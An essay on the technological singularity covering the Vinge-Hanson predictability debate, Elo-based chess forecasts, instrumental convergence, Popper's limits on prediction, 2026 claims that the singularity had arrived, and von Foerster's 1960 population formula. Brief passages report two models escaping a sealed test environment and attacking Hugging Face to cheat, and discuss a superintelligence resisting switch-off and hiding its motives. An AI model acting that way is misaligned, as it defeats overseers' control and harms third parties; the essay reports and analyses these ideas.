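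Someone who knew a superintelligence's goal might still know little about the world it would produce. If the goal were to maximize pleasure, it might be very hard to work out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure, and no human could imagine what the resulting experiences felt like. But knowing the goal would be enough to rule out a universe filled with park benches. Bostrom uses that as an example of a goal a superintelligence could have, though he couldn't see why anybody would give it such a goal.

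The weak point is the step from the makers' values to the machine's. Bostrom assumed in 1998 that the two would match unless someone made a serious mistake, but in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he argued that such mistakes are easy to make. If they are, the possible tracks include one for every goal a machine might acquire by accident, and there may be a great many such goals.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes an earlier, simpler case from the physicist James Clerk Maxwell. When a traveller stands on a watershed between two valleys, an imperceptible deviation decides which valley they will go down into, so nobody can predict which. Yet anyone with a map can describe both valleys and predict that the traveller won't stay on the ridge. Someone who says "catastrophe or utopia, and I can't tell which" may likewise know the possible outcomes but not which one will happen,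 whereas Vinge's wall would hide the possible outcomes too.

Hanson objected to the goldfish comparison, which treats intelligence as a scale on which no creature can understand another that is much higher up. He thought goldfish fail to understand us because, unlike us, they are incapable of abstract thought. The theory of computation sharply distinguishes restricted systems, which can do only certain things, from general ones, which can work through almost anything given enough time and memory. Damien Sullivan, another commentator, compared the difference between us and a superhuman mind to that between an old computer and a new one. The difference between a goldfish and a human is more like that between a wristwatch and a computer.

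But limits on time and memory matter a lot. If a machine thought a million times faster than a person, following one day of its reasoning step by step would take about 2,700 years. Hanson's argument therefore works only if people can grasp an outline of the reasoning without following every step, which they sometimes can. He pointed out how much people had learned about quantum computers after a few years of serious thought, when hardly any existed. He concluded that the future has no sharp horizon, and that our view of it "just fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual".

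Hal Finney, a programmer who wrote to the mailing list, thought the comparison with animals proved less than it seemed to, even if one accepted it. Butterflies have no idea what humans are, but they avoid large animals, which is a fairly good policy towards humans. Lice and cockroaches benefit from living with us. A simple creature can predict the parts of our behaviour that its picture of the world covers. This is only mildly reassuring, because that picture can leave out serious dangers, as a cockroach's leaves out insecticide.

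Part of the disagreement was about what "unpredictable" means. Michael Nielsen, a physicist, took it to mean that we have to assign the same probability to every possible future. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the result was far from unpredictable, because the evidence strongly favoured Clinton. On this definition, a single good reason to think one future more likely than another refutes the unpredictability claim. Equal probabilities are also hard to define, because they depend on how the possible futures are divided. Someone who divides them into catastrophe, utopia and an ordinary world gives catastrophe a one in three chance. Dividing utopia into utopias on Earth and utopias in space lowers that to one in four without any new evidence.

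Anders Sandberg, a Swedish writer on the future of technology, objected to the effect such talk has on people. He distinguished three meanings of "singularity": a transformation into something more than human, the point where progress stops speeding up and begins to slow, and a date beyond which we can't predict much. He thought the first was the most dangerous idea, because discussions of it so often end with the claim that nobody can predict anything about the world afterwards. That claim stops inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does for religious believers. Hanson agreed, and asked Vinge to rebuke the fans who scolded other people for trying to make predictions.

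### Vinge's retreat

Vinge admitted he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and fell back on the milder phrase "qualitatively less understandable". By then he had come to find Hanson's picture more plausible. Most of what happens in a human mind happens outside awareness, and the same might be true of a superhuman one. The part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge also said he liked speculating about superhumans, and that speculating was "a matter of life and death" if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it.

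That settled the argument about knowability but revealed a disagreement about timing. In *Singularity*, a message to the list on 7 September, Hanson (1998) accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found little to object to in the milder wording. He thought most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might be hard to imagine after another billion years of improving their technology. Hanson considered Vinge's timing radical because it put superhuman machines within a few decades and the unimaginable world a few years after that.

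Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, a reply that Hanson forwarded on 16 September, repeated the milder claim and added that it left the form of the post-human world "not at all specified or restricted". Yet in the same message he ranked the outcomes he thought most likely. He put a very sudden takeoff across many small networked devices first, and no singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complexity, second. Hanson (1998) replied within the hour, also under the title *Singularity*, complaining that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were not part of the concept.

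This is close to the charge that the concept is empty, and it comes from someone who had wanted the concept to succeed. The retreat did remove some content from Vinge's thesis. "Nobody can predict anything about the world after a singularity" is a bold claim that people could test by writing down predictions beforehand. If those did much better than guesses, the claim would be false. "Qualitatively less understandable" is far more credible, but it is hard to see what would refute it, because it doesn't specify how much less.

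Vinge later made a stronger claim. *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand's summary of a later talk, reports that Vinge expected a transformation so profound that the other side of it is "unknowable". Orban heard much the same from Vinge in 2008, along with an objection Vinge had first met in 1982. The roboticist Hans Moravec had agreed with everything except the word "singularity", because the change would look smooth to anyone who took part in it. "I intend to ride that curve," Moravec said. Vinge granted that his claim might not matter if people became smarter along the way. What is unpredictable therefore depends on who is predicting, and when. Someone with an enhanced brain could forecast 2060 quite well in 2059, but that doesn't help anyone who has to make a decision now.

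A 1998 post to the same list, headed *Re: The Singularity*, distinguished two meanings of "unpredictable". One is the ordinary failure to predict what will happen, which is common among science-fiction writers. People in 1798 couldn't predict what 1898 would be like, and people in 1898 couldn't predict 1998. The other is being unable to imagine the possibilities at all, which was what worried Vinge. But Benjamin Franklin, in the eighteenth century, had already imagined preserving people so that they could be revived much later.

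### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky answers the strong claim of the event-horizon school with an example from chess. If you could predict every move Garry Kasparov would make, you could play as well as he does by making those moves yourself. So a weaker player can't reliably predict a stronger one's moves, but can predict who will win.

Say you guess each of Kasparov's moves correctly 30% of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, your chance of guessing them all is 0.3^40, or roughly one in 10^21. The result is much easier to forecast. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the standard system of chess ratings, in which a player who leads by d points has an expected score of

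1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, a lead of 400 gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. The forecast therefore becomes more certain as the gap widens, although the moves become harder to follow. (A score of 0.91 doesn't have to mean 91 wins in 100 games. It could also be 82 wins and 18 draws.)

This belief about strength can be tested. Kasparov describes playing 32 chess computers at once in Hamburg in 1985 and beating them all. If the machines had been his equals, and there were no draws, the chance of that result would have been one in 2^32, about one in four billion. A spectator who couldn't follow a single game could have correctly forecast that Kasparov would win and seen the evidence for it. A forecast based on the Hamburg result would have been wrong in 1997, when Kasparov lost a match to the IBM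 computer Deep Blue. So forecasting the winner this way depends on knowing who is stronger, and a superintelligence is stronger than us by definition.

Yudkowsky also used the example to show how a strong player's unpredictability differs from randomness. Suppose a novice writes down honest probabilities for Kasparov's next move in every position, and a computer then chooses its moves at random according to those probabilities. The novice finds the computer as hard to predict as Kasparov, but the computer plays badly. If the novice gives blunders a total probability of even 5% at each turn, the computer has only a 13% chance of getting through 40 moves without one. When the computer makes a surprising move, it is probably a mistake, but if Kasparov makes one, the novice has probably missed something.

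The same thing happens outside chess. If a friend drives you to the airport through a city you don't know, you can't predict any of the turns, but you can predict that you will arrive. We work out where a falling stone will land from its path, but we can predict where the driver will end up without knowing the route, because the driver chooses each turn to get to the airport.

Greater skill helps only when skill can affect the outcome. A superintelligence playing noughts and crosses against a careful ten-year-old will draw, and at roulette it will lose money at the same rate as everyone else, unless it finds some way to cheat. The possibility of cheating makes prediction harder. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't foresee a strong chess program's moves but knows it won't knock the board over. We couldn't rule out actions of that kind by a mind that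 was superhuman at everything. We could expect it to get what it wanted, but we wouldn't know what kinds of action it would take to do so.

The forecast also fails if we don't know what the smarter mind wants. In chess, the rules define winning and players nearly always try to win, but a grandmaster who wanted to lose to a small child could do it just as reliably. Suppose a player is rated 400 points above the opponent, and you think the player is equally likely to want to win or to lose. A player with that advantage who tries to win has an expected score of about 0.91. If one who tries to lose scores about zero, your expected score for the game is half of 0.91, or about 0.45. That is close to the 0.5 you would forecast for two equal players, so knowing the player's skill barely changes your forecast if you don't know the player's goal.

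The chess example therefore refutes the strong event-horizon claim, but this kind of prediction requires knowing what the new minds will value, which we don't know. Bostrom's attractors require the same information. A machine that hid its motives could mislead us about what it values.

### Predictions that don't need the goal

One proposal is to look for behaviour that would be useful whatever a machine's goal was. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it as "instrumental convergence". A machine whose goal is to cure cancer and one whose goal is to make paper clips will both do better with more computing power, energy and raw materials. Both will also do worse if someone switches them off or gives them different goals, so each has a reason to prevent that.

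Bostrom had made such a prediction in the 1998 debate. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He didn't attribute this to any particular goal, and more matter is useful for most goals. Vinge had suggested that we see no sign of alien civilisations because they are too strange for us to interact with. If Bostrom was right, their strangeness wouldn't hide them, because even very strange minds would use up stars.

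One serious objection is that what is true of most possible goals may not be true of the goals machines will actually have. Suppose a machine can go left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, which involves acquiring resources and leads to nine. If each of the ten outcomes is equally likely to be the machine's favourite, there is a 90% chance that it will go right. But nobody chooses a machine's goals at random. If its makers have trained it to want the outcome on the left, and the training has worked, the chance is zero. The 90% figure depends on an assumption about the machine's goals, so the prediction does need some information about them.

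Defenders of the idea can reply that companies and governments want machines that carry out large, long-term projects, which need resources. This is plausible, but the prediction then depends on what the makers want. A machine that aims only to check a proof by Friday and then stop has little use for extra resources. Nielsen made a related point in 1998, when he remarked that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. Very intelligent beings might not want to dominate us, or might want things we don't compete for, just as most bacteria don't compete with us. Vinge liked the comparison and wondered whether superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster. He added that, unfortunately, second- and third-rate superhumans might still be on Earth with us.

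So instrumental convergence supports the conditional forecast that a superintelligence with a large, open-ended goal and no effective restraint will try to acquire resources and resist being switched off. This forecast has plenty of content, because people could observe evidence against it without understanding the machine's thoughts. For example, such a machine might let people dismantle it even though this did nothing to further its goal.

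### Knowledge that nobody has yet

There is another argument for a wall, and it doesn't depend on how clever anyone is. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, Popper set out to show that nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
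2. We can't predict by scientific methods how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So we can't predict the future course of history.

The argument depends mainly on its second step. If we could work out today what we will discover tomorrow, we would have discovered it today. Popper applied this to any predictor, including a calculating machine, and to whole societies of predictors, so a superintelligence couldn't foresee its own discoveries either.

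The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave a more vivid version in *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Old Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A listener asks what a wheel is. The prophet describes the rim, spokes and hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, which leaves nothing to predict. MacIntyre concluded that nobody can predict an invention that depends on a radically new concept, because stating the prediction requires the concept.

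Both arguments block predictions of what people will discover, but they leave room for predictions that describe a discovery only by what it does. Our Stone Age prophet could safely say that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Good's prediction is allowed for the same reason, since he predicted better machines without guessing the principles they would work on.

Popper said that his argument rules out social predictions only when they concern developments that depend on new knowledge. A patent office can forecast how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what is in any of them. MacIntyre likewise counted statistical regularities among the things that make social life partly predictable.

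The argument also applies to every period of history, with or without superhuman machines, so it can't by itself show that prediction becomes impossible at any particular date. But it does imply that faster progress would shorten how far ahead we can forecast. Suppose that forecasts become outdated after 20 years of discoveries at the present pace. If the pace rose twentyfold, they would become outdated in one year. This supports much of Vinge's claim without his goldfish analogy, but it requires progress to speed up first, and it predicts only that our forecasts will become outdated sooner.

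Some forecasts don't go out of date, because they concern what nobody can do. Nielsen proposed basing forecasts on the limits set by physics and mathematics. If nothing travels faster than light, a superintelligence that arises on Earth in 2060 can't reach a star 100 light-years away before 2160, whatever its goals and however intelligent it is. In 1982 physicists proved, using only principles known since the 1920s, that no device can perfectly copy unknown quantum states. So people can discover further limits on future machines without first inventing the machines. The limits are only as secure as the theories behind them, and Nielsen conceded that they were "arguably not so interesting", since they reveal little about how anyone will live.

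Kurzweil wants to predict much more, including the price of computing decades ahead. He compares technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the pressure of the whole gas follows simple laws. Similarly, nobody can say which company or invention will succeed, but the overall trend may still be smooth. For trends like this, it is a fair answer to Popper, because a forecast of calculations per dollar doesn't describe the computer that will perform them.

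The gas laws work so well because molecules are numerous and nearly independent, so their random differences mostly cancel out. The variation left in the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of molecules. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10^22 molecules, so that variation is less than one part in a hundred billion. The average of 100 independent research projects would vary a tenth as much as a single project. But research projects share ideas, suppliers and investors, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between any two were 0.1, the average of 100 projects would vary 33% as much as a single one, and the average of a million would still vary 32% as much.

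People, unlike molecules, can also react to forecasts about them. Sandberg pointed out that Moore's law depends partly on what the industry expects, and that if a needed technology came ten years late, companies might lower their expectations or build different kinds of machine. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 debate, objected to calling such trends laws. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be the size of a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. He also suspected that people watch whichever trend is growing fastest, and so tend to pick the ones that are about to slow down. They had been excited about population, then energy, then space travel, and by 1998 they were excited about computer memory and speed. Vinge agreed that people do this, but thought computing deserved special attention because powerful hardware might lead to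 superhuman intelligence.

If a single superintelligence took over most of the inventing, Kurzweil's comparison would be weakest just when he needed it most. His trends come from many human engineers competing in many companies, so their differences can cancel out. With one dominant inventor they could not, and forecasters would again have to ask what the superintelligence wanted.

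## Is "singularity" too vague a word to be tested?

In 2026 two prominent people in technology said that the singularity had come. The first was Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX. In late January, when AI agents were posting messages to one another on a new social network called Moltbook, a company director, Bill Lee, wrote, "We're in the singularity." Musk replied "Yeah" and wrote the next day that these were "just the very early stages" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*).

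Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Days earlier, two OpenAI models had broken out of a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, reports that Musk made the same claim on X.

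On 22 November, Musk wrote that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" and welcomed everyone to the singularity (Mark, 2026, *Elon Musk*). Two days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI. According to a forum post (srmanuel, 2026, *Welcome to the Singularity*), Musk greeted a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software with the same welcome that day.

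In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the scientist and AI sceptic Gary Marcus had already complained in the summer that none of these speakers had defined the word, and that as far as he knew nobody else had asked them to. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, of the University of Sydney, argue instead in Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge: a machine exceeds human intelligence and repeatedly improves itself. They think today's AI does neither. A model's internal settings stay fixed once its training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from the break-in.

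That definition is clear enough, but narrower than Vinge's. He allowed for a singularity that came from improving human brains, without a self-improving machine.

### Four definitions, one set of facts

Marcus tried several definitions himself and answered no to all of them. The facts of late 2026 give a more mixed result.

If a singularity means growth that has run out of human control, it has not happened. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing centres. Brian Jackson, a research director whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that OpenAI had been able to shut down the models that attacked Hugging Face, and that the models had been working on a task humans gave them. But the same Axios article describes the singularity as the moment when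 machines begin accelerating their own evolution. By that definition it has happened, because Anthropic had said that its AI, Claude, was already helping to build more powerful AI.

Another definition, which Marcus takes from an interview with Kurzweil, is that humans merge with AI by linking their brains to computers and become much smarter. That hasn't happened, and Kurzweil doesn't expect it until about 2045.

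Loss of foresight is harder to judge. The joint forecast of November 2025 was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. If algorithms count as science, that forecast failed within a year, which looks like a failure of foresight, at least about AI research. But Musk still makes forecasts with dates, which is inconsistent with believing that foresight has ended. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes a post of 31 August in which Musk said that AI would do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

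The same post is a problem for Musk under the fourth definition, machines that are better than any expert at everything. In August he said this was sixteen months away, even excluding physical work. By November he was calling superintelligence "unequivocal". Either AI reached that level in under three months or he had changed what he meant. His case is much stronger for mathematics alone, since mathematicians had failed to settle the Riemann hypothesis since 1859.

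### Ambiguity and vagueness

Some of these disagreements come from ambiguity. Suppose surgeons could implant chips that made people far cleverer, while every AI system stayed firmly under human control. Kurzweil could call that a singularity. Someone who used the word to mean machines escaping human control could say that no singularity had happened. No experiment could settle their dispute, because they would agree about the chips, the people and the machines. They could easily settle it by explaining what each meant by "singularity".

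A definition of "singularity" can still be vague. Suppose a singularity begins when AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors "with minimal human guidance", which is how Axios describes full self-improvement. If people put a million hours of guidance into one model and ten hours into a later one, the first clearly falls outside the definition and the second clearly falls inside it. But we couldn't tell whether a model that took 50,000 hours falls inside it, even with a complete record of those hours, because nobody has decided how much guidance "minimal" allows.

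The reaction to the Riemann proof may be a real case. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that on the day Musk wrote that superintelligence had arrived, Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that it was arriving soon. Both men had access to the same proof. If they also meant the same thing by "superintelligence", it is hard to think of a further fact about the proof that would settle which of them was right.

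Not every dispute is about words, though. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) describes two South African experts who agreed on the test but not on whether it had been met. Ambiguity can't explain their disagreement, so either they disagreed about the facts or the case was borderline.

Writers sometimes deal with ambiguity by joining the meanings with "or". Harillo Pla (2026), in *Technological Singularity*, finds no clear definition of the concept and settles on one in which intelligent machines, enhanced biological minds or both overtake ordinary humans. This stops people talking past one another, but the prediction then rules out less, because either development would fulfil it.

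Sandberg distinguished three meanings of "singularity" in 1998 and listed nine in *An Overview of Models of Technological Singularity* (2010). The nine seem more orderly when sorted by what someone would have to measure.

| What to measure | Sandberg's definitions |
|---|---|
| Growth of technology or the economy | Accelerating change; progress that becomes infinite in a finite time; the point where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow |
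| How much technology improves technology | Self-improving technology; intelligence explosion |
| Ability compared with the best humans | Emergence of superintelligence |
| Accuracy of forecasts | A horizon beyond which nobody can predict |
| No agreed measure | A shift to a new form of organisation; a crisis brought on by growing complexity |

Most of the definitions in the list can be tested in principle, if each is taken separately. The problem is that one word is used for all of them. Even within the first row, someone who sees growth begin to slow could claim that the singularity has arrived under one definition and is no longer coming under another.

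### A trilemma

A 2023 paper in *Philosophy & Technology* argues for giving up the word "singularity". Its author says believers can treat the word as literal, metaphorical or meaningless, and objects to each option.

In the literal, mathematical sense, a singularity is a point where a formula breaks down, as 1/*x* does when *x* is zero. In a simple model of water going down a drain, the speed is a constant divided by the distance from the centre, so the speed at the centre is infinite in the model. Real water never moves infinitely fast, so the infinity comes only from the formula. The author concludes that a literal technological singularity would likewise appear in theory but probably never in nature.

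This is right about infinity, but few singularity theses need infinity. Vinge said in 1998 that his did not. The philosopher David Chalmers, who described machines that design their successors faster and faster, accepted that physics would stop the process somewhere and was interested in how far it might go first. The trilemma's author replies that Chalmers must defend either the infinity or a metaphor. But there is a third option, as the drain example shows. The formula fails at the centre, yet it still correctly predicts that water one centimetre out moves about ten times as fast as water ten centimetres out.

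In the metaphorical sense, a singularity is a technological change that radically alters civilisation, usually predicted for the middle of this century or earlier. Believers argue that progress has long been accelerating, will keep accelerating for some decades and will transform our bodies, minds and societies as a result. The author mainly objects that the data "underdetermine" this hypothesis, meaning that they fit a rival hypothesis equally well, since an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it begins to level off.

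A hypothesis that fits the data no better than its rival is not an empty one, because the two can predict different things later. Let *E* be the value on an exponential curve and *L* the ceiling of an S-curve that starts out alongside it. The S-curve then has the value

*E* / (1 + *E*/*L*).

When *E* is 1% of the ceiling, the S-curve is about 1% lower than the exponential, a difference that would be hard to detect in real measurements. The gap is about 9% when *E* is 10% of the ceiling, and 50% when *E* reaches the ceiling. If the exponential doubles every two years, it grows from 10% to 100% of the ceiling in less than seven years. After another ten years it is 33 times as high as the S-curve, and it would be clear without statistical analysis which curve was right.

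But nobody knows the ceiling in advance, so any record of exponential growth so far also fits an S-curve with a high enough ceiling. If growth continues, supporters of the S-curve can raise the ceiling. The trilemma's author comes close to doing this. He treats S-shaped growth as a natural law, like that of a species that runs short of food, and concedes that some S-curves that once fitted well have failed to match later data. But he attributes these failures to biased software, poor data or the forecaster's choices, not to any violation of the law. If a believer in the singularity defended an exponential curve this way, critics would accuse them of making it unfalsifiable.

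Even a correct S-curve may not help the critic much. Everything depends on whether growth levels off before or after it has transformed human life. (Rabbits level off too, sometimes after eating most of the vegetation.)

The author's last option is that "singularity" is nonsense, in which case claims that use it can't be falsified and count as pseudoscience by Popper's standard. But a sentence can make sense even if it can't be falsified. "A singularity will happen some day" is unfalsifiable, but it makes sense once somebody picks a definition. Having nine meanings makes the word ambiguous, not meaningless. Marcus went through the definitions answering no, and could hardly have done so if the word meant nothing.

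### Doing without the word

The trilemma fails to show that every singularity thesis is empty, but its author may still be right that people should drop the word. It encourages them to move from claims about fast growth to claims about infinite growth, and its meaning is easily stretched. Hanson has used "singularity" for any overwhelming departure from earlier trends, and counted the beginnings of farming and of industry among past examples. The author compares him to Humpty Dumpty, who tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Hanson could use the plain description instead. The author would rather see researchers work on practical problems than search for the right definition, and grants that superhuman machines may arrive whatever we call the event.

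Most of the predictions can be made without the word "singularity". Good didn't use it in 1965, Musk's August forecast doesn't contain it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* finds the most extreme versions highly improbable, but takes seriously the idea that AI improving itself could make models much more capable in a short time, with consequences for safety. All of that can be stated as a claim about self-improvement. Some questions also become easier to ask without the word. The philosopher Max More, for instance, asks whether people could keep accelerating change while avoiding an intelligence explosion, a question that can't be expressed if "singularity" covers both.

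The claim "We are in the singularity" doesn't survive removing the word "singularity", because nothing is left until the speaker supplies a replacement. Altman had described his own version in a 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", in which the transformation is gradual and people get used to each advance. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that if a singularity can begin while daily life still seems normal, anyone can treat each new ability of AI as another sign of it. The charge of emptiness fits this version better than Good's or Vinge's, unless Altman says what would have shown that the singularity had not begun.

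### Drawing the line

Philosophers use the term "precisification" for making a vague word precise by choosing one of the boundaries that ordinary usage permits. "Tall", said of a man, might begin at 1.80 metres or at 1.85, but not at 1.20. In 1975 the philosopher Kit Fine developed a theory in which a vague sentence is true if it is true on every permitted boundary, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

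This explains how a vague prediction can fail. If 2045 turns out much like 1995, "There will be a singularity by 2045" will be false on every reasonable definition of "singularity", so nobody will need to agree on one first. "We are in the singularity", said in 2026, can't be settled this way because it is true on some definitions and false on others.

Philosophers can accept "neither" as an answer, but a forecasting contest has to produce a winner. Forecasters therefore replace the loose term with a measurable condition, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the condition was met. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives a 90% probability that by the end of March 2027 AI agents will succeed at least half the time on software tasks that take humans eight hours or more. The forecast is to be checked using results from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI can manage,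 "and/or other publicly available evaluations". Even this rule leaves a gap, since two evaluations might disagree.

Another of Khoja's questions is about a system that can tell whether a chess player has broken the rule that a player who touches a piece must move it. The question allows for borderline cases by setting a separate standard for them. The system should miss fewer than 1% of blatant violations, and in cases that humans find ambiguous, it should give a reasonable justification more than 90% of the time.

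### The Marcus-Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms as Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten things by the end of 2027:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
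2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write books of Pulitzer calibre.
8. Write screenplays of Oscar calibre.
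9. Make paradigm-shifting scientific discoveries of Nobel calibre.
10. Turn proofs written in ordinary mathematical language into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human involvement. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. At those odds, Brundage's side of the bet is worth taking, on average, only for someone who thinks he has more than a 10 in 11 chance of winning, or about 91%. In early 2025, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance on the Metaculus forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

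The two men soon had to amend the wording. Obituaries now have to match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*, and combining existing code doesn't count. For the mathematical task, a system has to convert 20 out of 20 papers, all of which rely on theorems already in computer libraries. This standard is severe, since a system that converted 95% of such proofs correctly would have only a 36% chance of getting 20 in a row (0.95^20).

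The list makes the original question much clearer, but it still contains vague terms like "engaging" and "Pulitzer-caliber". Marcus and Brundage give a panel of judges broad discretion to interpret them. If AI does everything on the list except the three tasks that mention prizes, it scores seven and Brundage loses. He therefore needs the judges to accept at least one machine-made book, screenplay or discovery as comparable to the work of the most gifted humans.

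The bet has about a year left to run, and the judges haven't ruled. Marcus put the number of completed tasks at "no more than two" in his reply to Altman, and at "approximately zero" in his September post. He is a party to the bet, and didn't explain why the number had fallen. The Riemann proof has since made the lower figure harder to defend. It came as 17 million lines that a computer could check. The tenth task is different, because it requires converting other people's proofs into that form, but the Riemann proof suggests that it is within reach. The proof is a borderline case for the ninth task, and the list was supposed to remove such cases. The mathematician guided Claude for part of the way, so the judges would have to decide how much human involvement is "little". They would also have to decide whether a theorem can be a scientific discovery of Nobel calibre when there is no Nobel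 prize for mathematics.

### Passing the test without the thing

The drawback of an exact condition is that a machine can meet it and still lack the ability it was meant to indicate. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test*, Musk said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would meet his definition of superintelligence. This test is clear, and AI has passed it. But it doesn't follow that AI far exceeds the best humans in practically all intellectual work, since someone can prove a theorem without being able to write a great novel.

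The error can also go the other way. A second Metaculus question is about when somebody will announce the first general AI system. To count, a single system must hold up through a two-hour conversation with people trying to expose it as a machine, do well in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions. A machine that settled every open problem in mathematics but could not assemble the model car would not count, and the question would stay open.

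Marcus and Brundage avoided the Ferrari problem by leaving out all physical tasks, so that the bet wouldn't depend on progress in robotics. They agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, which is a weaker claim than that it had started to redesign itself. Brundage could win with models whose internal settings never change after training, and by Riemer and Peter's definition there would still have been no singularity.

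## What became of the singularity dated 13 November 2026?

A singularity in the size of the human population avoids most of the trouble over definitions, because people can be counted. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) wrote in *Doomsday*, a short article in the journal *Science*, that the population would "approach infinity" on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were two of his students.

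The day has passed, and the world has about 8.3 billion people, the figure that *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) gave a month beforehand. The forecast plainly failed, but it is harder to say which of the ideas behind it also failed.

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Suppose a population of N people grows according to

dN/dt = aN^(1+e),

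where dN/dt is the number of people added per year, a is a positive constant, and e is zero or more. Dividing by N gives the growth rate, aN^e.

If e is zero, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. A population that starts at N₀ has N₀ exp(at) people after t years, which is finite however large t is.

If e is greater than zero, the growth rate rises as the population grows. This is hyperbolic growth. Dividing both sides by N^(1+e) and integrating gives

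1/N^e = 1/N₀^e − (e × a × t).

The right-hand side falls by the same amount every year, so it eventually reaches zero, and N is then infinite. This happens after 1/(e × a × N₀^e) years, where aN₀^e is the starting growth rate. With a starting growth rate of 2% a year, it takes 50 years if e is 1, 500 years if e is 0.1, and 5,000 years if e is 0.01. Even a tiny positive e gives a date, though it may be very distant.

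When e is 1, each doubling takes half of the time that remains. Scott Alexander's essay *1960* imagines a world with 100 million people in AD 1, where the first doubling takes 1,000 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before. There are 200 million people in the year 1000, 400 million in 1500 and 1.6 billion in 1875, and the population becomes infinite before 2000. (Good's intelligence explosion uses the same sum if each generation of machines takes half as long to design as the last.)

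### The 1960 fit

In models of animal populations, growth usually slows as numbers rise. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-curve and level off. Von Foerster and his students thought humans were different because they can talk to one another and form coalitions. A large enough coalition acts like a single player in a game against nature. More people make a stronger coalition, which makes everyone safer and better fed, so the growth rate should rise with the population.

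To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ onwards and fitted a hyperbolic curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the date in years. The exponent 0.99 corresponds to an e of about 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The typical gap between the curve and the estimates was about 7%.

The predicted date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, from May 2021 to May 2032. The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), explained that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The day is at least compatible with the figure 2026.87, because a hundredth of a year is nearly four days and the rounded number covers roughly 12 to 16 November.

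Von Foerster had trained as a magician in Austria and knew how to hold an audience. He and his students wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve to death but would be "squeezed to death". The historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found that they had first planned to write "choke". MacEachern writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that von Foerster never publicly revealed how seriously he meant any of it. The formula does predict such crowding, but only at the very end. One day before the predicted date, it gives about 62 trillion people, or one for every two square metres of land.

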